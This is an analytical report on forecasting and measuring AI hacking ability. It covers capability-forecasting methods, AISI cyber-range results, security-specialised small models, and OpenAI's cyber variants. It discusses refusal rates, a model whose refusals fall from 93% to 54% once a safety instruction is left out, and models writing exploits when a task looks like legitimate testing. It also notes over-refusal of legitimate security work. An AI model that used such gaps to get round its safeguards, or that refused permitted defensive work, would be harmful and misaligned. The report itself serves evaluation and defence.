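The last step links these numbers to the ability of interest. Ruan and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve of the kind Epoch AI uses for its index:

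score ≈ σ(β₁s₁ + β₂s₂ + β₃s₃ + α), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the model's three numbers, and the fitted weights β₁, β₂ and β₃ indicate how much each matters for the task. In the standard setup, the researchers fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and used it to predict the scores of 30 stronger ones.

The method worked on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. With many models on the chart, the apparent jumps became smooth curves, and the method often located the steep part of the curve using only models barely better than chance. Ruan and colleagues published their fitted curves in May 2024. That September they checked them against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions held up well. They also predicted GPT-4's score on two tests of models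 acting as agents from much weaker models, and programming skill weighed heavily in the prediction. This is encouraging for forecasting hacking, which also depends on programming and long sequences of actions.

Ruan and colleagues did not validate the method on hacking, but *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) applied a closely related one to Cybench's 40 capture-the-flag tasks. This method fits a straight line from a model's release date to its Elo rating, which comes from people's votes on which of two chatbots gave the better answer, and then an S-shaped curve from the Elo rating to the Cybench score. When tested on past results from general benchmarks, it had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for forecasting directly from the release date.

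Pimpale and colleagues forecast that Cybench scores would reach 55% in January 2026 with a simple setup and 66% with the best publicly known one. By April, Mythos Preview had essentially saturated the benchmark, according to Epoch AI. The forecast was right that scores would rise, but it was probably too low even allowing for the three-month gap, since a curve at 66% in January was unlikely to be near the maximum by April. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low because it didn't account for models that use more computing power while answering. They also noted that few people had yet put much effort into getting high scores on Cybench.

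These methods need at least a faint signal of the target skill from existing models, and they assume that the relation between general ability and that skill stays the same. That assumption is reasonable if hacking skill is a by-product of better coding and reasoning. But if a developer starts training a model directly on exploit tasks, its hacking scores could rise well above the forecast based on its general scores. Outsiders may therefore find an emergent capability easier to predict than one that a developer deliberately trained.

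### Forecasting by fine-tuning weaker models

Snell and colleagues tackled the harder problem of predicting when an ability will appear while every available model still scores at chance. They had found in experiments that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and that more fine-tuning data lowers the threshold further. They could therefore lower the threshold to the level of existing models, measure how it moved with the amount of data, and estimate where it would be without fine-tuning.

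They proceeded as follows:

1. Take many saved versions of a small model from different points in its training, and record the pre-training loss L of each. This is the average error in guessing the next token, so a lower L means a stronger model.
2. Fine-tune each version on the task several times, using a different number of examples D each time, and test the results.
3. Fit the scores to A · max(E(D) − L, 0) + B. The score stays at the floor B until the loss falls below the threshold E(D), then rises with slope A. The threshold follows E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C, where k, a and C are fitted constants.
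4. Reduce D to the handful of examples that an ordinary prompt contains. The formula then gives the loss at which a model should acquire the ability without any fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to versions of a 3-billion-parameter open model and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The four tests covered general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar. Using all the versions of the small model, their predictions were within 0.1 of the true threshold loss on every test. They then withheld the stronger versions to see how early they could have made the prediction. They could predict the threshold for general knowledge and mathematics from models trained with about a quarter of the computing power needed to reach it, but needed about half for common sense and grammar.

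Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that pace, the better results would give about a year and a half of warning and the worse ones about eight or ten months. Snell and colleagues say these results fall far short of the thousandfold range of computing power that OpenAI has shown for abilities that have already begun to appear.

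Their most demanding case was APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models scored close to zero. They forecast that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters (range roughly 250 to 500 billion). Nobody could check this, because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Of their tests, APPS is also the closest to hacking. Their paper mentions malicious software as a capability that such forecasts might one day warn about, but its experiments don't test it. They doubt that fine-tuning would work as well for agents that must combine many skills, as an attack on a network requires. The method also measures a model's strength by its pre-training loss, which doesn't capture what the model learns later through reinforcement learning. If much of the recent progress in hacking came from that training, the forecast would miss it.

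A hacking version would also require the forecaster to make models better at hacking, by training them on a set of solved exploit tasks. This is less worrying with small models that start from near zero, but it probably limits the work to developers and trusted evaluators. Even a successful forecast would only give the point at which a model first does better than chance. Snell and colleagues designed the formula to locate that point and did not try to predict how good later models would become.

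### The trend in hacking tasks

AISI measured hacking more directly and fitted a curve to the models' time horizons. In November 2025, it estimated that the 80% time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the faster pace did not depend on one unusual release.

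The two estimates give very different forecasts. A doubling time of eight months multiplies the time horizon by about 2.8 in a year, while one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 5.9. AISI estimated the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. From there, the time horizon would reach eight hours around the start of 2029 at the slower rate and around September 2027 at the faster one.

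Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. By May 2026, Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Six tasks are too few to establish an eight-hour time horizon, and Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend line, but the models still arrived far sooner than expected from either trend.

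Other measurements show a similar pace. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, tested models against the working times of ten security professionals. Using a 50% success rate, Lyptus estimated a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. AISI calculated 4.2 months for general software tasks from data collected by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The similar figures for software and hacking are consistent with the two skills improving together, but don't prove it.

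AISI said that its curve was not a prediction, and it could not tell whether the two new models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. Its tests had also stopped being informative at the top end, because without the token limit, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon.

### What was foreseeable

It was easy to foresee that models would get better at hacking. Every series of measurements was rising before Mythos Preview, and AISI's step counts showed models getting further into a network attack. Governments and companies had no good reason to expect hacking skill to stay at its 2025 level.

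Dates were much harder to predict, even for specialists. Epoch AI's index put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of its trend. AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, its hardened network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had done so. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The faulty router made the test easier than AISI had intended, which explains some of the forecasting error but probably not all of it.

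It was even harder to foresee how capable the models would be. A trend in task length can be used to predict how long a task a model can handle, but not how the model will approach it. In Zero Energy, the Astra models designed experiments and built their own tools to get through services they had not been told how to attack. Help Net Security reports that AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. When a model passes every task in a suite, the evaluator learns only that the model's ability is above a certain level, so even a forecast that looks correct may have been too low.

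A developer is better placed than outsiders to predict such a capability because it knows how it will train the next model. If it adds thousands of exploit tasks to the training, it can expect the model to write better exploits, even if it can't say how much better. Outsiders would still be extrapolating from the old training methods.

None of these methods predicts how much damage a capability would cause. A real attacker must first get into a network, avoid its security team and either bypass the model's safeguards or work without that model. Zero Energy had no security team, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zero Energy was also small and ran entirely on its owner's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation,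 but he told organisations to reassess their resilience.

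## How far does security training take a small model?

A forecast based on general ability can be badly wrong if a developer trains a model specifically for security. The effect of that training is easiest to see in small models, because their makers often publish both the method and the scores. Security training can make a small model better than much larger ones at classifying flaws, but there is far less evidence that it can make one a capable attacker.

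### How Cisco made Foundation-Sec-8B

Foundation-Sec-8B began as Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Cisco took the base version, which had only been pre-trained, and continued pre-training it on 8 billion tokens of security text (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report*). The resulting model knew more about security but could only continue a text, so it wasn't yet much use for answering questions.

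Cisco then made a chat version, which Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) describe in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report*. The team fine-tuned the model on example conversations, then trained it on people's preferences between answers. They tried not to teach it new security facts at this stage, because earlier research suggested that adding knowledge during fine-tuning makes a model more likely to make up facts.

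For the reasoning version, Cisco went back to the security-trained base model and fine-tuned it on about two million worked examples, which Cisco generated with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A little over a quarter of the examples concerned security, and about a third covered mathematics and programming.

Reinforcement learning followed. The model wrote five answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward r of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. The training method, called GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question. In its standard form, an answer's advantage is

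A = (r − mean of the five rewards) / (their standard deviation).

If two of the five answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8, and training makes the right ones more likely. If all five are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The model therefore improves only on questions it can already sometimes answer.

The program checked only the final answer, so the model sometimes wrote a single word, such as "No", instead of its reasoning. Yang and colleagues fixed this by penalising missing or trivial reasoning.

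### What the training gained

The table compares the reasoning version with Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen-3-8B (a newer general model of the same size) and OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. All scores are percentages from Yang and colleagues.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Foundation-Sec-8B | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning flaws to weakness types | 53.1 | 75.3 | 54.2 | 72.8 |
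| The same task with newer flaws | 47.3 | 70.4 | 46.4 | 70.1 |
| Threat-intelligence knowledge | 60.7 | 69.1 | 64.9 | 81.9 |
| Multi-step threat questions | 33.5 | 41.1 | 39.5 | 64.3 |
| Broad security knowledge (SecBench) | 74.9 | 72.5 | 83.5 | 88.8 |

Foundation-Sec-8B did best at reading a description of a known flaw and choosing its type from a standard catalogue. Most of the gain on this task came before the reasoning training, since Cisco's earlier chat version already scored 70.4%. Foundation-Sec-8B scored slightly below the ordinary Llama model on broad knowledge and far below Qwen. Qwen, which had no special security training, also beat it on five of the ten security tests, so choosing a better base model can matter as much as specialising.

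High scores on such tests can also come from leaked answers. Weerawardhena and colleagues found that Primus-Reasoning, a security training set from another team, overlapped with most of the questions in the first test in the table. Cisco built the second test from recent flaws partly to guard against this. Foundation-Sec-8B's lead over the other small models on that test suggests its skill is real.

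The specialist kept most of its general ability. It matched the ordinary Llama model on school mathematics and was 1.5 points behind on broad knowledge, 2.4 behind on programming and 4.6 behind on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning improved its mathematics but slightly reduced its score in programming, a skill needed to write exploits.

Its refusals were less robust. It refused or safely handled 93% of 400 harmful requests when Cisco added a standing instruction about safety, but only 54% without it. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the instruction out.

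None of the ten security tests requires the model to attack anything.

### CyberPal 2.0

IBM's CyberPal 2.0 models, which range from 4 to 20 billion parameters, show a similar pattern. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) started from three Qwen3 base models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b. They already had about 403,000 security instructions and answers, built from sources such as public catalogues of attacks and rules for detecting them, but the answers were often too short to teach much reasoning.

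Human experts therefore helped design a format for each of 105 kinds of task, listing the steps a good answer should contain. A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, searched for evidence and rewrote the answers to follow these formats. Levi and colleagues mixed these longer answers with some of the original short ones, so that the finished model could give either long or short answers.

The 20-billion-parameter model came first at linking vulnerabilities and bug reports to types of weakness, and the 4-billion-parameter model came second. Both beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini and Google's Sec-Gemini v1. On knowledge of threats, CyberPal came second to Sec-Gemini, which can draw on Google's own threat-intelligence data. The researchers all work for IBM, which they disclose.

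The rival models date from 2024 and early 2025, but their age matters more for some tasks than others. In Cisco's tests, GPT-5 beat o3-mini by ten points on threat knowledge but by only two at assigning weakness types. Progress in general models seems to have helped little with that second task, perhaps because it depends on knowing how people apply the catalogue's labels, which a small model can learn from examples.

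### The case for domain-specific models

In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) make the much broader claim that security needs its own models because frontier general models aren't reliable enough. They work for SuperIntel, which made the two specialised models they tested. Those models have 80 billion parameters, which is too large to count as small specialists.

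In the first test, each model read one function at a time and decided whether it was vulnerable. Of the 150 functions, 78 were vulnerable and 72 were harmless. SuperIntel's defence model correctly identified 66 of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 7 of the harmless ones. OpenAI's Codex 5.3 identified 64 and wrongly flagged 11, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the most, 72, but wrongly flagged 31. SuperIntel had trained its model to answer "benign" when unsure, so part of its advantage comes from a more cautious threshold.

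Even the best of these results would be hard to use on a whole codebase. If a fraction b of functions are vulnerable, and a model flags a share s of the vulnerable ones and f of the harmless ones, the share of its alarms that are real is

sb / (sb + f(1 − b)).

About half the functions in the test were vulnerable, and 90% of the defence model's alarms were real. If only one function in a thousand were vulnerable, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real at the same error rates. Dahiya and colleagues are right that false alarms are a serious problem, but their model also has this problem.

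Their second test used five web applications containing 118 known flaws. The main results come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on a general model:

| Set-up | Flaws found, out of 118 |
|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 17 |
| With security tools added | 36 |
| With a structured testing method added | 83 |
| Fixed program that calls the model for some steps | 68 |

These totals give 14% and 31% for the first two set-ups, higher than the 4–8% and 10–19% in the paper's abstract. The large improvement came from giving a general model a professional tester's procedure, not from security training. SuperIntel's own models found a similar number of flaws when Dahiya and colleagues used them in the fixed program. This is good evidence that better software around the model helps, but weak evidence that specialised models do.

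Refusals are a better argument for specialising, because a defender may reasonably prefer a weaker model that does the work. GPT-5.4 refused legitimate testing in two or three runs out of five, and the team couldn't get access to Mythos Preview.

The results also don't conflict with the general models' scores on exploit benchmarks. In ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the flaw is known to exist and the hard part is building the attack, so a tendency to flag harmless code has little effect on a model's score. SuperIntel does not appear to have published scores for its models on either benchmark.

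### Training small agents on hacking competitions

Other researchers have trained models to act, which is closer to what an attacker needs. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) packaged 658 capture-the-flag challenges so that agents could attempt them repeatedly under identical conditions. They kept 486 good records of attempts, checked by running the challenges, and trained models on them. The models gained up to 9.9 percentage points on three capture-the-flag benchmarks, including Cybench.

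*Cyber-Zero* (2025) describes a way to train models for security work without running any challenges. The method turns people's published write-ups into simulated records of an agent working towards a solution. Models trained on these records came close to proprietary models on capture-the-flag tests.

A gain of nearly ten points from fewer than 500 examples is impressive. The models probably didn't learn much new about security from so few examples, so they may mainly have learned to work through a task with tools, using knowledge they already had. But general models were improving quickly and had essentially saturated Cybench by April 2026. Real attacks are also usually longer and messier than competition tasks.

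No small specialist model appears to have a published score on ExploitGym, ExploitBench or any of AISI's cyber ranges. High scores would be surprising, since Claude Opus 4.6, a much larger model, never achieved full code execution on ExploitBench, but somebody should still run the tests.

### Can small models find the flaws that Mythos Preview found?

AISLE, a company that sells AI tools for finding and repairing flaws, argued in April 2026 that much of Mythos Preview's skill was already widely available. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the relevant code from flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to other models. All eight recognised the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw, including gpt-oss-20b, which uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

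These were general models, and not all were small. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 671 billion parameters. The experiment therefore shows how small a model can be and still recognise certain flaws, but it doesn't test the effect of security training.

The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. Only gpt-oss-120b explained it fully, even though the prompt pointed to the faulty number comparison. Qwen3 32B described the code as sound.

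Recognising the FreeBSD flaw is also weaker evidence of skill than it first seemed. After a reader's challenge, Fort showed each model the repaired function three times. gpt-oss-120b correctly called it safe every time, but gpt-oss-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a vulnerability every time. A model that flags almost any code will also flag a real flaw when given the function that contains it.

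*Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much results depend on the code a model is given. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models on the same two flaws, eight times each per test. Given only the faulty FreeBSD function, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified part of the mechanism in all 16 of their runs. Given the whole file, they identified part of it as their main finding in only 2 of 16. On the whole OpenBSD file, only one of the 40 runs across all five models named the right function as its main finding, and that run explained the flaw only in part.

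AISLE responded by no longer choosing the code by hand. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that goes through every file in a project without running the program. A cheap model writes a briefing on each file, uses it to look for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times while searching the rest of the code for evidence.

Given the whole 1,653-line FreeBSD file, the scanner found the flaw in three of three runs with gpt-oss-120b, two of three with gpt-oss-20b and one of three with Qwen3 32B. With the scanner, gpt-oss-20b also stopped raising false alarms on the repaired version. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test. The two companies may have scored answers differently, and AISLE's prompts were also tuned for memory errors in C and C++, the class this flaw belongs to.

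Fort then scanned about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest model at the time. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. He examined the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants, and some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and agreed to fix. Running the model cost under $100 in total, including scans of OpenBSD and all the benchmark runs.

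This is a good but incomplete answer to the complaint that the models needed to be shown the right function. Fort doesn't claim to have rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw, and he says the scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE's full system had found in OpenSSL. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two small open models, and both appeared to miss the known flaw at first.

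AISLE's full system has a stronger record. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that the system found six of 18 recently disclosed vulnerabilities in curl, where Mythos Preview's scan had found one. But the system uses many models, including Anthropic's, so its success is weak evidence of what a small model can do alone.

### Why recognising a flaw is easier than completing an attack

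A model reading the right function has nearly all the information it needs and has to make only one judgement. If it misses the flaw, someone can run it again. A scanner with a one-in-three chance of finding a flaw has an 87% chance of finding it at least once in five independent runs. The extra runs produce more false alarms, but a stronger model or a person can sort through them.

An attack such as AISI's 32-step one requires the model to make many correct judgements in a row. Retries help only if the model notices that a step failed and works out why. On a real network, repeated failures may alert defenders.

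Small models often lack that reliability. GPT-5.4-nano could spot a decades-old flaw in FreeBSD but couldn't reliably format its answer as Fort had asked, so he had to write a lot of code to interpret its output. An agent attacking a network has to issue exact commands hundreds of times. Even large models struggle. In Dahiya and colleagues' longer tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost track of the task and began probing at random, despite having a procedure to follow.

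Fort also asked seven models how they would exploit the FreeBSD flaw. They correctly explained which defences were missing and what general technique would work. But the attack needed more data than the flaw could deliver at once, and none found Mythos Preview's way around this. Some suggested plausible alternatives, which Fort did not test. AISLE does not claim to match Mythos Preview at writing exploits autonomously.

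Training on more security text won't necessarily fix these weaknesses, because they mostly concern planning, precision and recovery from mistakes. Reinforcement learning on exploit tasks could target them directly, but a small model that never completes a task gets no reward to learn from. Developers can get around this by giving partial credit, starting with easier tasks or training on a stronger model's successful attempts. They can also move some of the work into ordinary software, as Dahiya and colleagues did by having a fixed program run the tests and check the results. A small specialist with good software around it could therefore do more than it could alone, at least on the kinds of attack its designers planned for.

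## What does cyber-specific training add to a frontier model?

OpenAI released four cyber variants in 2026, and each can be compared with its parent model. Any difference in score may come from how often the models refuse requests as well as from how skilled they are.

If a model attempts a share a of the tasks in a test and solves a share q of those it attempts, its score is

S = a × q.

Cyber-specific training can make a model refuse less often or make it better at hacking. OpenAI's cyber training has greatly reduced refusals. Its effect on hacking ability has been uneven and, according to the best available figures, smaller than the improvement from one general model to the next.

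### The variants that came before GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI unveils GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after rival announces AI model* (2026) describes it as a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for defensive work, and says OpenAI offered it to a limited number of organisations because it was designed to be more permissive. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity* adds that it could reverse-engineer compiled programs. Fine-tuning may have added this ability, or GPT-5.4 may already have had it but been more likely to refuse such requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published scores that would show which explanation is right.

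The next variant, GPT-5.5-Cyber, at first differed from GPT-5.5 almost only in what it was willing to do. OpenAI had trained the preview to be more permissive during approved work. The company said that it did not intend the preview to do significantly better than GPT-5.5 on security benchmarks, according to ChatAI's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5-Cyber Amid Growing AI Cybersecurity Race*.

In June, OpenAI replaced the preview with a full version that it called both more permissive and more capable. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) gives three comparisons with the parent model:

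| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% | 3.8 |
| SEC-bench Pro (long searches for flaws in complex software) | 63.1% | 69.8% | 6.7 |
| ExploitGym (turning known flaws into working exploits) | 25.95% | 39.5% | 13.55 |

CyberGym was nearly saturated, so the variant had little room to improve there. The ExploitGym gain is much more impressive, and refusals probably don't explain most of it. They could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5.5 had refused about a third of the tasks that the variant attempted (1 − 25.95/39.5 ≈ 34%). In ExploitGym's own tests with OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 times on a set of 898 flaws, or about 4%.

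This assumes that OpenAI also switched off the filters for GPT-5.5, which it didn't specify in its announcement. OpenAI gave no scores for the preview, which would have been a better control than GPT-5.5 because it already refused less but hadn't yet received the extra skill training.

### GPT-5.6-Cyber

OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber on 10 August, a month after its parent, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the company wanted the training to make the model better at specialised work, such as finding zero-days and building exploits that chain several flaws together, and less likely to refuse requests that could serve either an attacker or a defender.

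OpenAI measured refusals with an internal set of requests on advanced subjects, including chained exploits and ways around login checks. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. Sol completed 1.5%, rising to only 2.0% under Daybreak Blue, an access tier that removes the system-level safeguards for approved defenders. Nearly all of Sol's refusals on these requests therefore came from its training rather than those safeguards.

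A request counts as completed if the model responds instead of refusing, so the 95.0% measures the model's willingness to respond, not how many of its answers would have worked.

We also can't infer that Sol refuses nearly all security work, because OpenAI chose subjects on which general models are especially cautious. Sol with Daybreak Blue access outscored the variant on ExploitBench, where the task is to attack a known flaw in V8 inside an isolated environment. So a model can refuse almost every direct request for an attack tool and still write exploits when the task looks like legitimate testing.

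The skill results were mixed. GPT-5.6-Cyber beat both Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber on ExploitGym. It also beat Sol on an internal test in which the model looks for new flaws in the current release of an open-source project, demonstrates the most harm they could do and writes up the results. The score depends on how serious the flaws are, how accurately the model rates them and how good the write-up is. OpenAI credits the specialised training for GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead.

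Sol did better than the variant on a similar internal test, in which the model searches a project that contains at least one known flaw and submits a report. OpenAI thinks the variant lost points because it sometimes wrote shorter, less detailed reports. If so, the variant may be as good as Sol at finding flaws, though a maintainer fixing them would still prefer Sol's reports.

The ExploitBench result is harder to explain away, because OpenAI had trained the variant specifically to build exploits. At the standard limit of 300 turns, Sol did best and used its tokens more efficiently. The gap narrowed when OpenAI allowed 600 turns. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason more extensively than Sol and uses more tokens. A plausible explanation is that the training made the model more thorough but slower, which hurts when turns are scarce but helps when there are plenty.

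OpenAI grades dangerous capabilities under its Preparedness Framework, whose top two levels are High and Critical. It had already treated the parent model as High for cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and it gave the variant the same rating. The variant had improved on some tasks that OpenAI directly trained it for, but not by enough to reach Critical.

OpenAI also used GPT-5.6-Cyber to search real software. The model found two flaws in V8 that could be combined to escape the engine's sandbox, three critical flaws in a popular database and, in an operating system kernel, over 400 that could give an attacker higher privileges. These are serious flaws, but OpenAI did not report an equivalent search with Sol. Sol could find some flaws of this kind. When Irregular tested it, Sol started from a read-only account on a widely used database server and broke through the server's permission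 system. Irregular estimated that this would typically take an experienced practitioner several days.

The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, a security company and customer, said GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models had failed to finish over several weeks of on-and-off attempts. He did not say whether Sol was one of those earlier models, so his account has the same gap.

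### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber

On 3 September, 24 days after launching GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI released a general model, GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) rates it Critical for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. OpenAI uses this rating to mean that Astra, with suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step.

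With the safeguards off, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench and 42.4% on ExploitGym, while Sol scored 78.5% and 30.3%, according to Finance.ua's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra*. Despite its perfect score, Astra had not mastered attacks on V8. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored 39.0% on a version of ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Astra may have learned something about the older flaws in training, or the newer ones may be harder to exploit.

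OpenAI then trained a version of Astra for security and released it on 5 November as GPT-6 Cyber. It scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI rated it Critical, so in both generations the variant got the same rating as its parent. Each level is broad, so a variant could be considerably more skilled than its parent and still get the same rating, but the move from High to Critical came with the new general model.

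Refusals again explain the most dramatic result. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks on a test called RemoteExploitBench, while Astra with Daybreak Blue access refused all of them. In the formula above, Astra's *a* was zero, so it would have scored zero however skilled it was. The test is also small. GPT-6 Cyber failed one task, which suggests that there were about 20.

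A new test of attacking web applications is more useful, because Astra attempted at least some of it. GPT-6 Cyber found 40.3% of what there was to find and Astra found 32%. If the models were equally skilled, Astra would have had to refuse about a fifth of the work to produce this gap. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying the variant outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks "even when Astra does not refuse the request". This is the right comparison, and it implies the training raised q. It would be much more useful if OpenAI gave each test's score with refused tasks left out.

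The largest numbers came from searches of real code. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that they also used it to write working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown. A July study with Sol had produced exploits for 166.

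That is nearly a sixfold increase, but without a count for Astra, we can't tell how much came from the specialised training and how much from the move from Sol to Astra. The result also depends on spending. According to The Vanguard USA, TechCrunch put the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, which is roughly $1,300 per working exploit. ETV Bharat reports that the two Linux studies used the same testing system, but OpenAI could still have spent more on one of them or given the two models different flaws to start from.

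### Specialising compared with waiting for the next model

Press reports give ExploitGym scores for both general models and both of their variants, which allows a simple calculation:

| ExploitGym | General model | Cyber variant | Gain from specialising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 generation | 30.3% | 32.1% | 1.8 points |
| GPT-6 generation | 42.4% | 48.5% | 6.1 points |
| Gain from the new generation | 12.1 points | 16.4 points | |

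On average, specialising added about 4 points and moving to the next generation added about 14. Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, also beat GPT-5.6-Cyber by more than 10 points, although OpenAI had released the specialised model less than a month earlier.

The 1.8-point gain may be due to chance. If OpenAI ran each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks once per model, and the results were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about two points. The 6.1-point gain is less likely to be due to chance, and the 12.1-point gain is much less likely to be.

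Points also become harder to gain as a model approaches the maximum score. Not all of ExploitGym's flaws can be exploited. If the true maximum is 65%, the figure Epoch AI used, Sol had 34.7 points left to gain. GPT-5.6-Cyber gained 5% of those points and Astra gained 35%. Astra had 22.6 points left, and GPT-6 Cyber gained 27% of them. By this measure, specialising the GPT-6 model helped nearly as much as the step from Sol to Astra, but specialising the GPT-5.6 model still helped very little.

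The June figures are another reason not to treat this calculation as a rule. Specialising GPT-5.5 added 13.55 points on ExploitGym, more than the step from Sol to Astra did. Irregular found Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, which had also found the most severe flaws that Sol uncovered. In July, it was reasonable to conclude that specialised training mattered more than a new general model, but Astra reversed that within two months.

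It isn't clear why the gain from specialising fell from 13.55 points to 1.8 and then rose to 6.1. OpenAI may have used some of GPT-5.5-Cyber's training in Sol, leaving less for the next variant to add. It had already trained a general coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, directly to find vulnerabilities, so it had no rule against this. The system card describes Astra's training only in general terms, as diverse datasets followed by reinforcement learning.

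Any parent model in the table may already have had a good deal of security training, in which case the gain from specialising measures only the effect of the additional training. The gain from a new generation could also include the effect of deliberate security training as well as better general reasoning. The table therefore shows, at most, that a model sold for general use gained more than a model sold for security did. We can't use it to work out how much of Astra's skill was emergent.

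### Whether the scores are comparable

OpenAI evidently changed its version of ExploitGym after June, so the June scores can be compared with each other but not with later ones. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% in June. OpenAI said in August that GPT-5.6-Cyber outperformed it, yet GPT-5.6-Cyber's score is now given as 32.1%. OpenAI explains in a footnote to the August announcement that it used a "new internal implementation" for all its ExploitGym results.

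Even in June, OpenAI's set-up probably differed from the published benchmark. A score of 25.95% matches 233 successes out of 898, more than the 226 flags that Mythos Preview captured in Anthropic's runs. But Mythos Preview ranks above GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's index, so OpenAI may have allowed more time or counted successes differently.

The four later scores look more consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber's 32.1%, from November, is slightly above Sol's 30.3%, from September, which fits OpenAI's statement in August that the variant was better. This is only weak evidence that the later scores come from the same version of ExploitGym, because the November reports describe a remote target that the August description doesn't mention, and OpenAI warns that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models.

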